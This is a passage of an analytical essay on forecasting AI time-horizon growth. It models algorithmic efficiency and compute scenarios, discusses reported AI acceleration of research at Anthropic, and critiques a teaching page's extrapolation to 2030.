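*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates A by combining many benchmarks into one scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It finds that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's model with about a sixth of the computing power. A sixfold annual improvement is a continuous growth rate of ln 6, or about 1.79, per year.

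Suppose the computing power used in training has grown fourfold a year, a rate of 1.39, while the horizon has doubled every 131 days, a rate of 1.94. Then k = 1.94/(1.79 + 1.39) = 0.61. The next table shows what happens if computing power stops growing.

| Next three years | Doubling time | Growth in horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs keep growing as before | 131 days | 330-fold |
| Computing power stops growing, algorithms improve as before | 232 days | 26-fold |
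| Computing power stops growing, algorithms improve at half the old rate | 464 days | 5-fold |

A forecast based on the calendar gives a 330-fold improvement in all three cases. The third case is plausible because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a shortage would also slow progress in algorithms. If both inputs grew steadily, Sahal's equivalence implies that past data provide little basis for choosing between the forecasts.

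Research may now be growing faster instead of slower, because AI does part of it. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) discusses evidence that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measured progress with an internal index of capabilities and concluded that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Outsiders can't check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

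Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, calculates how much AI must be helping the researchers. If effective compute grows twice as fast while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must supply all of the extra growth. At the rates above, they would have to improve 2.8 times as fast, within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. If research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, it rises with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra squares a range of 2 to 3, so AI must multiply researchers' labour by 4 to 9. The figure today may be nearer 10, because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

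The weakest step is Cotra's simplifying assumption that labour and experiments contribute equally. If labour contributed only a third, making algorithms improve three times as fast would take 27 times the labour.

The feedback also complicates the comparison with Wright's law. Better models raise research input, which in turn produces better models, so a forecaster cannot predict the input separately and then use it to predict the horizon. Nordhaus described the same problem of reverse causation for prices and production. If the feedback outpaces the growing difficulty of new discoveries, the doubling time will keep shrinking. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of this feedback reaches superintelligence within a year. If limited computing power or growing difficulty outweighs the feedback, the doubling time will lengthen even with far more research labour.

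### One doubling time extended to 2030

*AI Doubling Rate*, a teaching page, starts from a horizon of 5 hours in November 2025 and doubles it every seven months. Eight doublings later, in July 2030, the horizon is 1,280 hours, or eight months of human work.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every four months, the same period contains 14 doublings, and the horizon in July 2030 is about 82,000 hours, or 41 years of work. With METR's corrected doubling time of 129 days, it is about 24 years, and the interval around the 129-day estimate gives a range from 4 years to more than 200.

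Progress is already ahead of the page's dates, which suggests a faster rate. The page puts the horizon at 10 hours in June 2026, but Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February, and METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more by May. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar miss. In January 2026 the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low, although the wide interval for Opus 4.6 made that one reading weak evidence.

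The 2030 forecast also starts from the latest value, as a random walk with drift does, so it carries forward any error in that one measurement. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours, and that range alone would put the July 2030 figure between 700 and 3,100 hours.

Extending the line for that long also assumes that computing power and research keep growing fast enough, and that the rate for well-specified software tasks applies to whatever work the forecast's user has in mind. And it assumes that human time remains a usable measure of difficulty, though one expert would need eight months to time a single 1,280-hour task.
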